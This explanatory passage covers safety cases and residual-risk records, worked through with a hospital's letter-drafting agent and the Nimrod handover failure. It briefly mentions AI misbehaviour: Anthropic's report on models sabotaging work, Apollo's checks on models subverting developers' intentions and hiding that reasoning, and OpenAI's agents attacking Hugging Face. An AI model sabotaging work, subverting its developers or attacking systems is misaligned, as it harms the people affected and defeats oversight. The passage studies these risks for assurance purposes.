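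*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers of the most advanced models to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, but its definition of a developer excludes companies that build products on those models. A hospital can't treat a model developer's safety case as an argument about discharge letters. The hospital can use particular claims from that case if it records the conditions attached to them.

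### Assurance deficits

Safety arguments often mix reasons for thinking a system is safe with reasons for trusting the evidence. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon proposed separating the two. The main argument covers the system and its dangers, and a separate *confidence argument* covers *assurance deficits*, which are gaps in knowledge that limit confidence in the main argument.

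The team marks points in the main argument where it has asserted something that a reader might doubt. It can mark a step from smaller claims to a larger one, the use of a piece of context, or the use of evidence to support a claim. At each marked point, the confidence argument gives reasons to accept the assertion, lists the known deficits, and explains why any that remain are tolerable. The hospital's might include these entries:

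| Marked point | Deficit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The step from the four parts to the whole letter | Nobody has shown that the four parts include everything that could harm a patient | Open: a group of doctors and pharmacists has to review the list |
| The context "the present drafting agent" | The supplier could change the model without telling the hospital | Tolerable: the supplier must announce changes, and the hospital then repeats the test |
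| The test behind Goal 2 | One pharmacist judged all the letters and may have overlooked errors | Open: a second pharmacist has to read the letters that the first judged correct |

Separating the arguments keeps the main one short enough to read. It also stops a team from hiding a weak test behind a long description of how carefully they ran it. But someone has to keep a second document consistent with the first, and a reader who sees only the main argument may miss the deficits.

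### Defeaters and residual doubts

A confidence argument can only list the deficits somebody has noticed. Assurance 2.0, the method in Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto of the same name, therefore has teams search for *defeaters*, which are reasons their own case might be wrong.

An *undercutting* defeater weakens the link between evidence and claim. If the hospital tested the checker on letters from an old drafting agent, the results may not apply to letters from the new one. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false. If a family doctor's practice reports that a tenth of the letters the checker passed last month had the wrong dose, that report rebuts Goal 2.

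Bloomfield and Rushby compare the search for defeaters to the search for hazards in ordinary safety engineering, and want teams to document it just as carefully. One way to search is to write a *countercase*, which argues that the top claim is false. This helps because people who build a safety case usually want it to succeed, so someone else may need to be assigned to argue against it. When a team finds a possible defeater, it either shows through closer analysis that the objection is wrong, or changes the system or the argument to deal with it. The case should record the objections the team has answered as well as those still open, because the next reviewer may otherwise spend a week on one that is already settled.

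Assurance 2.0 also changes how a team weighs evidence. A result supports a claim only if it would be less likely were the claim false. One measure of this, by the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the chance of seeing the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with the chance of seeing it if *c* is false:

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

The result is positive when the evidence supports the claim, zero when it makes no difference, and negative when it counts against the claim. The hospital's checker passes 96% of letters whose medicines match the record and 20% of those whose medicines do not. A pass therefore scores (0.96 − 0.20) / (0.96 + 0.20), or about 0.66, as evidence that the medicines match. It scores zero as evidence that the allergies are correct, provided that allergy errors and medicine errors occur independently, because a letter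 is then equally likely to pass whether its allergies are right or wrong.

The ordinary probability of a claim can hide this difference. If 99% of letters list the allergies correctly, then so will 99% of the letters passed by a checker that contributes nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is usually enough to answer the question with "low", "medium" or "high", and they do not generally recommend calculating the measure with exact numbers.

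Some doubts will remain after the search, and Assurance 2.0 divides these *residual doubts* into three kinds. *Deductive* doubts concern whether the smaller claims together establish the larger one, as with the hospital's assumption that no other part of the letter can cause harm. *Evidential* doubts concern the strength of the evidence, such as a test that only one pharmacist judged. *Contextual* doubts concern the setting, such as a ward whose patients differ from those in the test. The remedy depends on the kind of doubt. More test letters will help with many evidential doubts, but they will not show that the list of parts is complete.

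Bloomfield and Rushby treat belief in a safety case as justified when the team has dealt with every doubt it has identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts may remain, but the team must have examined each one and made a conscious decision about it. This standard leaves open how anyone could know that the search for doubts was thorough enough, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a case fails the standard if there may be doubts the team does not know about.

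### When a doubt is tolerable

The most useful question about a doubt is whether it would change the conclusion if it turned out to be justified. The hospital's limit for medicine errors is 2% and the upper bound from its test is 1.8%, leaving a margin of 0.2 percentage points.

Suppose the test left out a small ward that writes 1 in every 1,000 letters. Even if all of that ward's letters were wrong, they would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, so the hospital can tolerate this doubt without estimating how likely those errors are. But a second doubt of the same size would use up the margin, so the team has to consider its doubts together as well as one at a time.

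The doubt about the pharmacist is more serious. Suppose a colleague rereads 100 of the 912 passed letters that the pharmacist judged correct and finds no errors. That result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, far larger than the margin. The colleague would have to read all 912. Even then, a letter with an error that both pharmacists missed would still be counted as correct.

When the worst case would change the conclusion, the team has to consider how likely it is and what it would take to find out. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) suggest ranking defeaters by their effect on numerical confidence in the top claim, their effect on the logic of the argument, the chance that they are justified, and the effort needed to resolve them. By this ranking, the hospital should check the prescribing record early. An out-of-date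 record would undermine the whole argument about medicines, doctors sometimes forget to update it, and a pharmacist could compare a sample of entries with what patients are taking.

A team can use a ranking to decide where to start, but it also needs to know how much work is enough. For car electronics and aircraft software, published standards set how rigorous the work must be for a given level of risk. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) has no such standard, so developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. Because a developer can change a threshold it set itself, it has good reason to write the threshold down before the results arrive.

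### The dispute over numbers

A single figure, such as "we are 95% confident in the safety case", would be a convenient summary of all these doubts. It describes confidence in the argument, unlike the 2% in "at most 2% of passed letters contain a medicine error", which describes the letters. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to the track record of a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right 19 times out of 20. A team can often gain confidence by claiming less. The hospital's own test has already disproved the claim that no passed letter contains an error, but it supports the weaker claim of "at most 2%".

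Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate confidence in a whole argument. *Bayesian* methods give each claim a starting probability and update it using the evidence. They need that starting probability even where nobody knows anything, as with the allergies. *Belief-function* methods divide belief into a part for the claim, a part against it and an uncommitted part. With no evidence about allergies, all of the belief would be uncommitted, so the ignorance would at least be visible.

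In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Graydon and Holloway found that people proposing these techniques usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. They also showed that the techniques could give implausible answers, and concluded that they needed more validation before anyone relied on them to decide whether to deploy a critical system.

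Averaging confidence across claims can give a misleading result. Suppose a team were 98% confident in 19 of 20 equally weighted claims but had no support for the claim about allergies. The average would be 93%, and a manager who saw only that figure would not know that an essential claim had no support.

Stricter methods avoid this fault but require very high confidence in every claim. Barrett and colleagues tried two of them on a safety case fragment whose seven components all had to hold. The *product* method multiplies the confidence in each component. The *sum of doubts* method adds the doubts about them and subtracts the total from 100%. With 95% confidence in each component, the product method gives 70% for the whole fragment and the sum of doubts method gives 65%. Both methods require about 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% for the whole.

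The product method is correct only if the components are independent. Summing the doubts is valid even if they are not, because the chance that at least one claim is false is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. The sum gives a lower limit on confidence, which is why its figure is lower than the product's. Barrett and colleagues expect the problem to get harder in a full safety case, with many more than seven components. They also note that a different structure might help, such as several diverse arguments for the same claim, although arguments, like checks, can fail together.

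Another difficulty is that somebody has to supply the starting figures. Barrett and colleagues used language models as the experts in an adapted Delphi method, in which panel members give estimates over several rounds and revise them after seeing each other's reasons. They argue that this makes the estimates reproducible and could make them more transparent than human judgement. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, though, and agreement among language models is weaker evidence than it appears, as Kohli's panel of nine judges illustrates.

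Bloomfield and Rushby take a middle position. In later work on Assurance 2.0, they argue that no single measure can capture confidence, and that a reader has to look at the positive support for the case, the defeaters raised against it, and the doubts that remain. They still find numbers useful in "what if" experiments, which can show how much the conclusion depends on a particular guess. Barrett and colleagues reach a similar view from their own trial. They found it hard to produce credible figures, but think trying to do so improves a safety case by making a team examine each part of it.

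A residual risk record may include a confidence figure alongside the list of doubts, but the figure should never replace the list. The hospital can act on "nobody has checked the allergies", but it can't tell from "93% confident" what needs fixing.

### Safety cases and risk reports for frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues analysed a fragment of an *inability argument*, an argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a certain harm. The top claim was that deploying the system posed no unacceptable cyber risk. Two claims supported it. The first was that the system would not make attackers more capable at conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even with no safeguards. The second was that it posed no risk of new kinds of attack. Both are sweeping, and one overlooked setting or technique could defeat them.

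It has become much harder to argue that leading models are not capable enough to be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers now have to argue that their safeguards will contain or control capable systems. These arguments tend to have more parts, some of which may fail together.

Barrett and colleagues list inductive steps and the type and quality of the evidence as sources of remaining doubt. They want people from outside the developer to look for flaws. They also suggest presenting confidence to executives in pictures where possible, since the people who decide on deployment may have little technical background. Their recommendations do not include naming an owner for each doubt.

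Anthropic's risk reports do a similar job to safety cases. Its 2025 pilot report considered whether its models might sabotage work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. Publishing such disagreements is valuable because a conclusion can survive the loss of one supporting argument but becomes more fragile with each loss. Anthropic's policy at the time gave final decisions about safeguards to its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. Those roles made them responsible for the decision as a whole, but did not give each doubt an owner.

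OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea to training instead of deployment. OpenAI proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Because the model is still changing, evidence from last week's version may not apply to this week's. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

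OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines include a formal search for defeaters. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team must respond to the report. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance review.

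This assigns responsibility more clearly than most AI safety documents do, but only for the safety case as a whole. If the dissent report raises ten doubts and the training team resolves seven, the leader is responsible for the other three along with everything else, and no particular person has to settle each one. A separate provision would help with errors that have already spread. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can undo its effects.

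The guidelines also have a heading on the completeness of residual risks. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines overall but worries that they tend to enumerate risks, and doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. A developer can deal with every risk on its list and still have no evidence that the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby address the same worry about enumeration with their extra claim that nothing else threatens the conclusion.

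The guidelines are also limited to reinforcement learning and don't cover deployment inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models and some risks from internal use. A doubt that remains after training therefore has to pass from one set of documents to another.

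OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. An internal advisory group may review the company's decisions and a board committee may oversee them, but the wording does not commit either body to examining every case.

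OpenAI also signed agreements that month with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. thezvi objects that the assessors have less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised, which could limit the doubts they can find. Apollo plans to publish its limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. If a finding rests on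 conversations with employees and Apollo cannot establish it independently, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

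## Writing a record of each unchecked item

A safety case describes a whole system, and a clinician with a letter to sign will probably never read it. She needs a residual record, which lists the unchecked items that apply to her letter and what to do about them. The record can be short, but it needs nine fields, and leaving out each one causes a different problem.

### The fields

A record starts with the *claim* that the unchecked item weakens and the version of the output that the record covers. If the output is a letter and someone edits it after the check, a record that doesn't name a version will seem to cover text that no program has checked.

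The *check* field records what a person or program examined and how, so that a reader can tell a program's comparison from a doctor's glance and a colleague can repeat the check. The *gap* field records what the check left out. Without it, readers would have to infer the gap from what the record omits, which the family doctor, who has never seen the checker, cannot do.

People in a new setting can use the *assumptions* to judge when to distrust a result. If a ward updates its prescribing records once a day, a morning comparison might be out of date, but staff would know this only if the assumptions include the checker's reliance on those records.

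*Size* is how often the problem occurs, and *severity* is how much harm it can do. An owner who has twenty open items and no severities will tend to start with the most frequent instead of the most dangerous. The record also needs to include how the size was measured. *Agentic, Context-Aware Risk Intelligence in the Internet of Value* (Magableh, 2026) describes a system that predicts crashes in cryptocurrency markets. In one week's evaluation, its predictions were right 99.34% of the time. But the evaluation covered only the thousand largest assets, which rarely crash, so a program that nearly always predicted "no crash" would also have scored very well. On a broader set of assets, the system was right about 53% of the time. A record with only the 99.34% figure would mislead anyone who used the system on smaller assets.

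If the record names no *owner*, everyone who reads it can assume somebody else is dealing with the item. The *required action* has to be something a person can do and later confirm, such as "ask the patient about allergies before signing" rather than "take care with allergies".

*Expiry* is a date or event after which nobody should rely on the record. Without it, this autumn's error rate could still be attached to letters that a different model writes next spring. *Links* point to earlier records that the new one replaces or depends on. If three departments each describe the allergy gap in their own words and nobody links the entries, closing one leaves the other two open.

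### Two records for the hospital

Here are the hospital's records for the medicine errors that get past its checker and for the allergies that nobody checks. The names and dates are fictional.

| Field | Medicine item | Allergy item |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | MED-1, version 1, 14 September 2026 | ALL-1, version 1, 14 September 2026 |
| Claim | At most 2% of adult-ward letters that pass the checker list medicines that differ from the prescribing record | Adult-ward letters that pass the checker list the patient's allergies correctly |
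| Check | A program compares drug names and doses in the final draft with the prescribing record. A pharmacist read 1,000 letters to test it | None |
| Gap | The program misses some real differences, and nobody knows which passed letters contain them | Every allergy entry, including allergies the letter omits |
| Assumptions | The prescribing record is up to date; the draft belongs to the right patient; the pharmacist recognised every error | Clinicians compare the allergies with the chart before they sign |
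| Size | 10 of 922 passed letters, or about 1.1% (95% upper bound about 1.8%) | Not sized: no check and no count of allergy errors in drafts |
| Severity | Serious: a wrong dose can put a patient in hospital | Critical: an allergic reaction can kill |
| Owner | P. Lowe, manager of the checker | J. Marsh, chief pharmacist |
| Required action | Clinician: read the medicines as if the checker had not run. Owner: repeat the test after any change of model | Clinician: confirm the allergies with the patient before signing. Owner: have a pharmacist check 300 letters with patients by 30 November |
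| Expiry | 14 December 2026, or any change to the drafting model or the checker, whichever comes first | 14 December 2026, when the medical director's three-month permission ends |
| Links | Test report; Goal 2 of the safety case | Medical director's decision; Goal 3 of the safety case |

Both records concern letters as a group, so a clinician cannot tell from MED-1 whether the letter she is reading is one of the ten. The required action therefore applies to every letter.

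ALL-1 contains no measurements, but it deserves attention sooner because the error rate is unknown and the harm can be fatal. Once the pharmacist has checked the 300 letters, version 2 of the record can replace "Not sized" with the result and link back to version 1.

### How a doubt changes on its way to a reader

People gathered the facts in both of these records. Many doubts in agent systems instead begin as numbers inside a program, such as a model's confidence in its own draft, and their meaning can change several times before anyone reads them. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, survey research on how such signals move through systems. They describe an uncertainty statement as ⟨*s*, *o*, *d*, *r*, (*a*, *c*)⟩, which has six parts:

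- *s*, the signal itself, such as a score, a label or a written warning.
- *o*, the object of concern, meaning what the doubt is about. It may be an output, the information that a decision needs, or the conditions under which the system operates.
- *d*, the decision role, meaning what someone uses the statement for. Examples are finding likely errors, choosing the system's next step and supporting a decision to approve the system.
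- *r*, the place where the statement is explicit enough to use.
- *a*, the person or component whose uncertainty it expresses.
- *c*, the person or component that uses it.

Their example is an assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. An employee asks whether she can approve a laptop purchase for a contractor as an exception under the travel budget policy. The assistant finds passages about limits for employees but very little about contractors. The doubt then takes four forms:

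| Signal | What it is about | What it is for | Where it is explicit | Whose doubt | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | The draft answer | Steering the drafting | Inside the model | The model's | The model |
| Score for the draft | The draft answer | Deciding whether to answer, decline or call a person | The system's stored data | The model's | The system |
| Warning that the policy passages seem incomplete | Whether there is enough information to decide | Informing the employee | On the employee's screen | The system's | The employee |
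| Note that questions about contractors often need a person | The system's operating conditions | Decisions about how to use the system | A lasting governance record | The system's | An auditor |

Every part of the statement changes between the second and third rows. In another version of the example, the assistant answers without calling a reviewer, and the system records the confidence level behind the answer in an audit log.

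Someone can misread the doubt at each change. Xia and colleagues call it *object drift* when a doubt about one thing turns into a doubt about another. A clinician makes the same kind of mistake when she takes "passed", which concerns the medicines, as a verdict on the whole letter. In a *role mismatch*, people use a signal for a decision it cannot support. A score may be good enough to decide which drafts a reviewer reads first but not which drafts nobody reads. Both errors can happen even when the number is accurate.

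Xia and colleagues also argue that if a signal disappears between two components, later governance cannot restore it. The policy assistant's score therefore has to go into the record when the system produces it. If the system stored the answer but discarded the score, an auditor would see the same fluent text whether the model had been confident or close to guessing. She could run the question again, but the model or the policy documents might have changed, and the new score would not be the one the system acted on. A new rule that people must review every low-confidence answer would not help with the old answers, because nobody could tell which ones had low scores.

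The six parts are useful for checking whether a record's subject and intended reader are clear, but they do not make a complete record. In particular, the person who uses a statement may not own the item. An employee can read the warning about contractors, act on it correctly and still have no duty to fix the gap in the policy. Xia and colleagues present their scheme as a way to compare systems, and they acknowledge that nobody has worked out what conditions keep a statement valid as it passes between components.

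### Formats from software security

Software security teams already exchange records that programs can read, and an agent developer could adapt several of their formats.

SLSA's *Verification Summary* is the closest to a plain "passed". SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for protecting how software is built. The verifier records whether the software passed or failed a named policy, the time, and a digest of the software (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). SLSA also recommends including a digest of the policy to identify its exact version. The hospital could use digests to tie each "passed" to one draft and one version of the checker's rules.

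The format also distinguishes an empty field from a missing one. An empty field for a program's dependencies (the other software it relies on) means the program has none, while a missing field means the verifier makes no claim about them. "Not sized" in ALL-1 similarly prevents a missing estimate from being read as zero.

The summary has no field for what the verifier left unchecked. A producer may add one, but programs that read the summary must ignore fields they do not recognise. The hospital could add "allergies not checked", but a standard program would skip it and act on "PASSED". This follows from the format's purpose, which is to let people rely on a verifier's decision without seeing the evidence behind it.

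VEX, short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, handles individual problems better. A VEX statement says whether a known security weakness affects a particular product. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), which the US cybersecurity agency published without making it official policy, allows four statuses:

- "Not affected" needs a reason, either from a list of five or in the author's own words.
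- "Affected" needs a statement that should describe what to do about it.
- "Fixed" means that the product contains a fix.
- "Under investigation" means that nobody has reached a conclusion yet. CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022) adds that an update will follow.

"Under investigation" would suit the allergy item while the pharmacist works through the 300 letters, because people wouldn't have to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" before they know. But VEX doesn't require a deadline, so an item could keep that status for years. VEX also lets an author mark a component as affected and the product that contains it as not affected. Similarly, the checker's allergy gap would not affect a letter whose allergies a pharmacist had confirmed by phone.

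A missing VEX statement has no meaning because the format has no default status. CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) treats whether and when to issue one as a business decision for most suppliers. The author of a statement must be a person or organisation, with any software tool listed separately. The author is responsible for what the statement says, but not necessarily for fixing the problem. Authors may add severity, an owner for the fix and an expiry date, but none of these is required. VEX also covers one identified weakness at a time. An author may invent an identifier for a gap such as the allergies, but the format does not prompt anyone to look for unexamined areas.

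OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, is NIST's format for security documents, and one organisation can use it to pass duties to another. *Leveraged Authorizations and Customer Responsibilities* (Ruf, 2020) describes how this works when one company runs its service on another's cloud. The cloud provider writes a *provided* entry for each protection the customer can rely on, and a *responsibility* entry for each thing the customer must do to set up a protection or fill a gap the provider has left. The customer replies with *inherited* and *satisfied* entries, each with the identifier of the provider's entry it answers. In one of Ruf's examples, the provider leaves part of a requirement on user accounts to the customer, who installs an extra component and describes in a *satisfied* entry how it meets the requirement.

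The hospital and the supplier of its extracting agent could use the same four entries. The supplier would write a *responsibility* entry for allergies in handwritten charts, and a program could then list every responsibility without a matching *satisfied* entry. The hospital writes the *satisfied* entry itself, so a match would prove only that the hospital had replied. The entries have no dedicated field for the size of a gap or for an expiry date, and they can name a role without naming anyone who holds it. NIST's *XML Definitions* contrasts this kind of entry with one that must identify a person or organisation, and a residual record needs the second kind. The four entries are part of OSCAL's format for security plans, but NIST's *XML Reference* calls the separate model for sharing them a prototype.

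The best model for the action and date fields is the *plan of action and milestones*, a list of known weaknesses that US government bodies keep for their computer systems. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, includes the staff, technology and money each correction needs, plus milestones and completion dates. NIST's OSCAL version can also record that a finding was a false alarm, or that someone changed its risk rating or accepted the risk.

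Two habits from these plans are worth copying. Under the older guidance of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, a provider keeps a weakness on the list of open risks even when it has permission not to fix it, and reassesses it periodically. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP POA&M Template* describes a form that keeps the original risk rating beside any adjusted one, so a later reader can see that someone lowered it. The form also has a column for weaknesses that only a supplier can fix, which records the date of the last contact with that supplier. That date must be within the past 30 days.

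FedRAMP has since changed who writes the plan. According to Ignyte, a compliance company that quotes the 2026 rules, government agencies should no longer ask cloud providers to turn their internal lists into plans for the agency, and a plan belongs to the agency when the agency is the one that must act. By that reasoning, the hospital should write a record for each weakness that requires it to act, rather than file its supplier's list of weaknesses as its own.

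A plan of action also has two limits for agent systems. It starts only after somebody identifies a weakness, and it describes the system as a whole, so a clinician reading one letter would not see it.

### Status fields in agent systems

Some agent designs from 2026 attach a status to each output. In Magableh's cryptocurrency system, for example, a field called validationStatus holds VALID, DEGRADED or FALLBACK. The system adds each output to an append-only log, and later programs reject any output with missing or malformed required fields.

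That rule makes it hard for a component to drop the status, but readers still have to know what the status means, and Magableh does not define the three values. Elsewhere, the paper uses DEGRADED to mark data whose sources disagree. FALLBACK presumably refers to the simpler backup modes that take over when the main one fails. An output can also follow the required form and still have incorrect content.

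The paper describes the remaining risks much better than the field does. A table lists seven kinds of attack, the defence against each and the risk that remains. For example, the system can detect a false price from one source by comparing it with others, but not if every source gives the same false price. A program that receives the word VALID gets none of this information. Magableh developed the system. Fixed rules made the decisions in its live trial, so the trial does not show how well the field works when a language model makes them.

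*RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a company's proposal for deciding whether an agent has done the job it was hired to do, sets out a more detailed design. Each verifier returns a verdict, its confidence and the evidence it relied on. The protocol grades the evidence, and no significant payment may rest on evidence below a grade the parties set in advance. A settlement starts as PROVISIONAL and becomes FINAL once the evidence grade and confidence are high enough, any conflict between verifiers is resolved and the time for appeals has run out.

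A hospital could use the same distinction and treat an agent's own report that the allergies are correct as weaker evidence than a pharmacist's phone call. But the decision that de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan outline has fields for fault and estimated loss, but none for items that no verifier examined. If the parties forgot to list allergies among the requirements, a letter could become FINAL with the allergies unchecked.

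### Choosing the form of the record

Prose can explain an unusual gap, but a program cannot reliably sort it, count it or detect missing parts, and an agent that condenses the text may leave the gap out. With separate fields, the hospital's software could hold back any letter whose record has no owner or has expired. Xia and colleagues recommend that developers include uncertainty in the agreed interface between components instead of treating it as incidental data. However, busy people fill in form fields with "n/a". A sensible compromise is to use fixed fields for the identifier, status, owner, expiry and links, and a sentence or two of prose for the gap and the assumptions.

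The hospital also has to decide whether to write records for each letter or for each batch. Copying MED-1 and ALL-1 in full onto all 922 passed letters would produce 1,844 copies, which would all be out of date as soon as somebody repeated the test. A single record for the batch is easier to maintain but can become separated from the letters. VEX addresses this by keeping shared details, such as the author, in a document that contains many statements. Anyone who takes a statement out has to create a new document and copy the relevant details into it. The hospital could likewise keep one copy of each general record and put its identifier on every letter, with separate records only for items that concern one patient. When a letter goes to the family doctor, who cannot open the hospital's files, the text of the relevant items has to go with it.

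Numbers are better than categories when somebody has measured the item. The hospital can compare 1.1% with its 2% limit, but it cannot do that with "low", which also doesn't show whether anyone counted. Xia and colleagues note that single scores pass easily between components but carry little information about what they cover, while richer descriptions are harder for the next component to use. The size field should therefore hold both the counts ("10 of 922") and the percentage. Categories work well for severity, if the hospital defines them, and for items nobody has measured.

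A clinician who has a dozen letters to sign, each with 15 items, has 180 items to read and will probably stop reading them. It is better to show each reader only the items she can act on. The clinician needs the line about allergies, but only the owner of MED-1 needs to know that a single pharmacist judged the test letters. Whoever selects the items can leave out one that the reader needs, so the letter should also give the number of items it does not show and where to find them.

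Even a short list loses its effect if the same line appears on every letter. For allergies, the hospital might do better with an empty box that the clinician must fill in after asking the patient. To find a workable length for the rest of the list, it could show some clinicians three items and others ten, and count how often each group carries out the required actions.

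## Naming an owner for each item and getting it accepted

Anyone can type a name into a record's owner field, and the person named may never hear about it. Industries that run dangerous equipment have rules about who may pass a risk to whom. These rules differ most in how much the receiver must know and whether they can refuse.

### Four conditions for a transfer

A residual item has moved to a new owner when four conditions hold:

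- The old owner has told the new one what is unchecked, how large the problem is (or that nobody knows), and what action it needs.
- The new owner can act on the item, which takes time, skill and access to the right information.
- The new owner has the authority to accept whatever risk remains after acting.
- The new owner has agreed, was free to refuse, and left a record of the agreement.

If any condition fails, the old owner still has the item, whatever the two parties signed. This working rule combines features of several sectors' rules. It does not settle legal liability, and a court may hold both parties liable regardless of their records.

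Two common arrangements can fail every condition for a transfer, even though they look like transfers. In one, the supplier of the hospital's extracting agent prints "Users must verify all allergies" in its manual. In the other, the hospital writes in its own plan that "a clinician reviews every letter".

| Condition | The warning in the manual | "A clinician reviews every letter" |
|---|---|---|
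| Told | The purchasing department has the manual, and the clinicians have never seen it | The clinician knows that she must read the letter, but not that no program looked at the allergies |
| Able to act | The patient has gone home, and nobody on the ward has time to phone | She has a dozen letters to sign before her next clinic |
| Authority | The purchasing manager may buy software but may not accept risks to patients | She may correct a letter, but may not suspend the drafting agent or decide that the hospital can do without an allergy check |
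| Agreed | Nobody asked the hospital; it installed the software | Her name was on the rota |

The hospital can check whether clinicians are able to act on the risk by calculating the time required. If confirming allergies takes a five-minute call per patient, the 922 letters that passed the checker need about 77 hours of clinicians' time. If the hospital orders the calls without making those hours available, it has not transferred the risk to the clinicians.

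A refusal also needs a next step. If the family doctor's practice declines to confirm allergies, the chief pharmacist can take the item to someone with power over staffing. The practice might also accept part of the item by agreeing to ask about allergies at the patient's next appointment. The hospital would then keep the risk until that appointment, and the record should include both owners and when the second takes over.

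### The Nimrod handover

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force flew for about 40 years. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 had just refuelled in the air over Afghanistan when its crew received two fire warnings. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishing system. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, recounts that the crew followed their emergency drills and turned for the nearest airfield. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board.

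Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official inquiry, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, on 28 October 2009. He concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. The danger had existed for years, because the manufacturers had fitted the first duct in about 1969, added another in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

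Three organisations worked on the Ministry of Defence's safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Integrated Project Team, which managed the aircraft, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to the *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the hazard of a fire at the hot-air duct.

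BAE Systems presented this work to the project team and QinetiQ at handover meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that the company misleadingly implied that it had finished the task, and deliberately withheld how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. Many of those had only a vague recommendation for "further work". In a later lecture, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. QinetiQ signed without reading any of BAE Systems' reports, and the project team had not read them carefully when it signed.

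The safety case and the handover failed in different ways, and even a completely honest handover would have passed on the safety case's poor analysis. The safety case missed the danger because nobody assessed it properly. The people involved widely assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway", so they treated the work as paperwork. H73 was on the list, but its entry did not make clear what could happen when fuel met a hot duct in a space with no fire suppression.

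The handover hid how much work remained. The project team could have refused to sign if it had known that 40% of the hazards were open, and it could have sent H73 back for a proper assessment. It could also have found this out by reading the available reports. The sign-off went ahead as it did only because one side concealed the remaining work and the other was inattentive.

Disclosure might still not have saved the aircraft. In the third phase, the project team worked through the outstanding hazards and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave called the basis for these decisions inadequate and unrealistic. The team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task without enough supervision, so the people who received the hazards were poorly placed to judge them. Haddon-Cave himself concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have found the danger and prevented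 the loss.

The 2004 sign-off failed one of the four conditions, being told, and probably a second, being able to act. It looked valid because the project team had a recognised role in signing off the work. The team's signature recorded its agreement to the finished work, but could not count as agreement to take on hazards it did not know were open. The crews and engineers at the Nimrods' home base were even further from agreeing, since they had no part in writing the safety case and few of them knew it existed.

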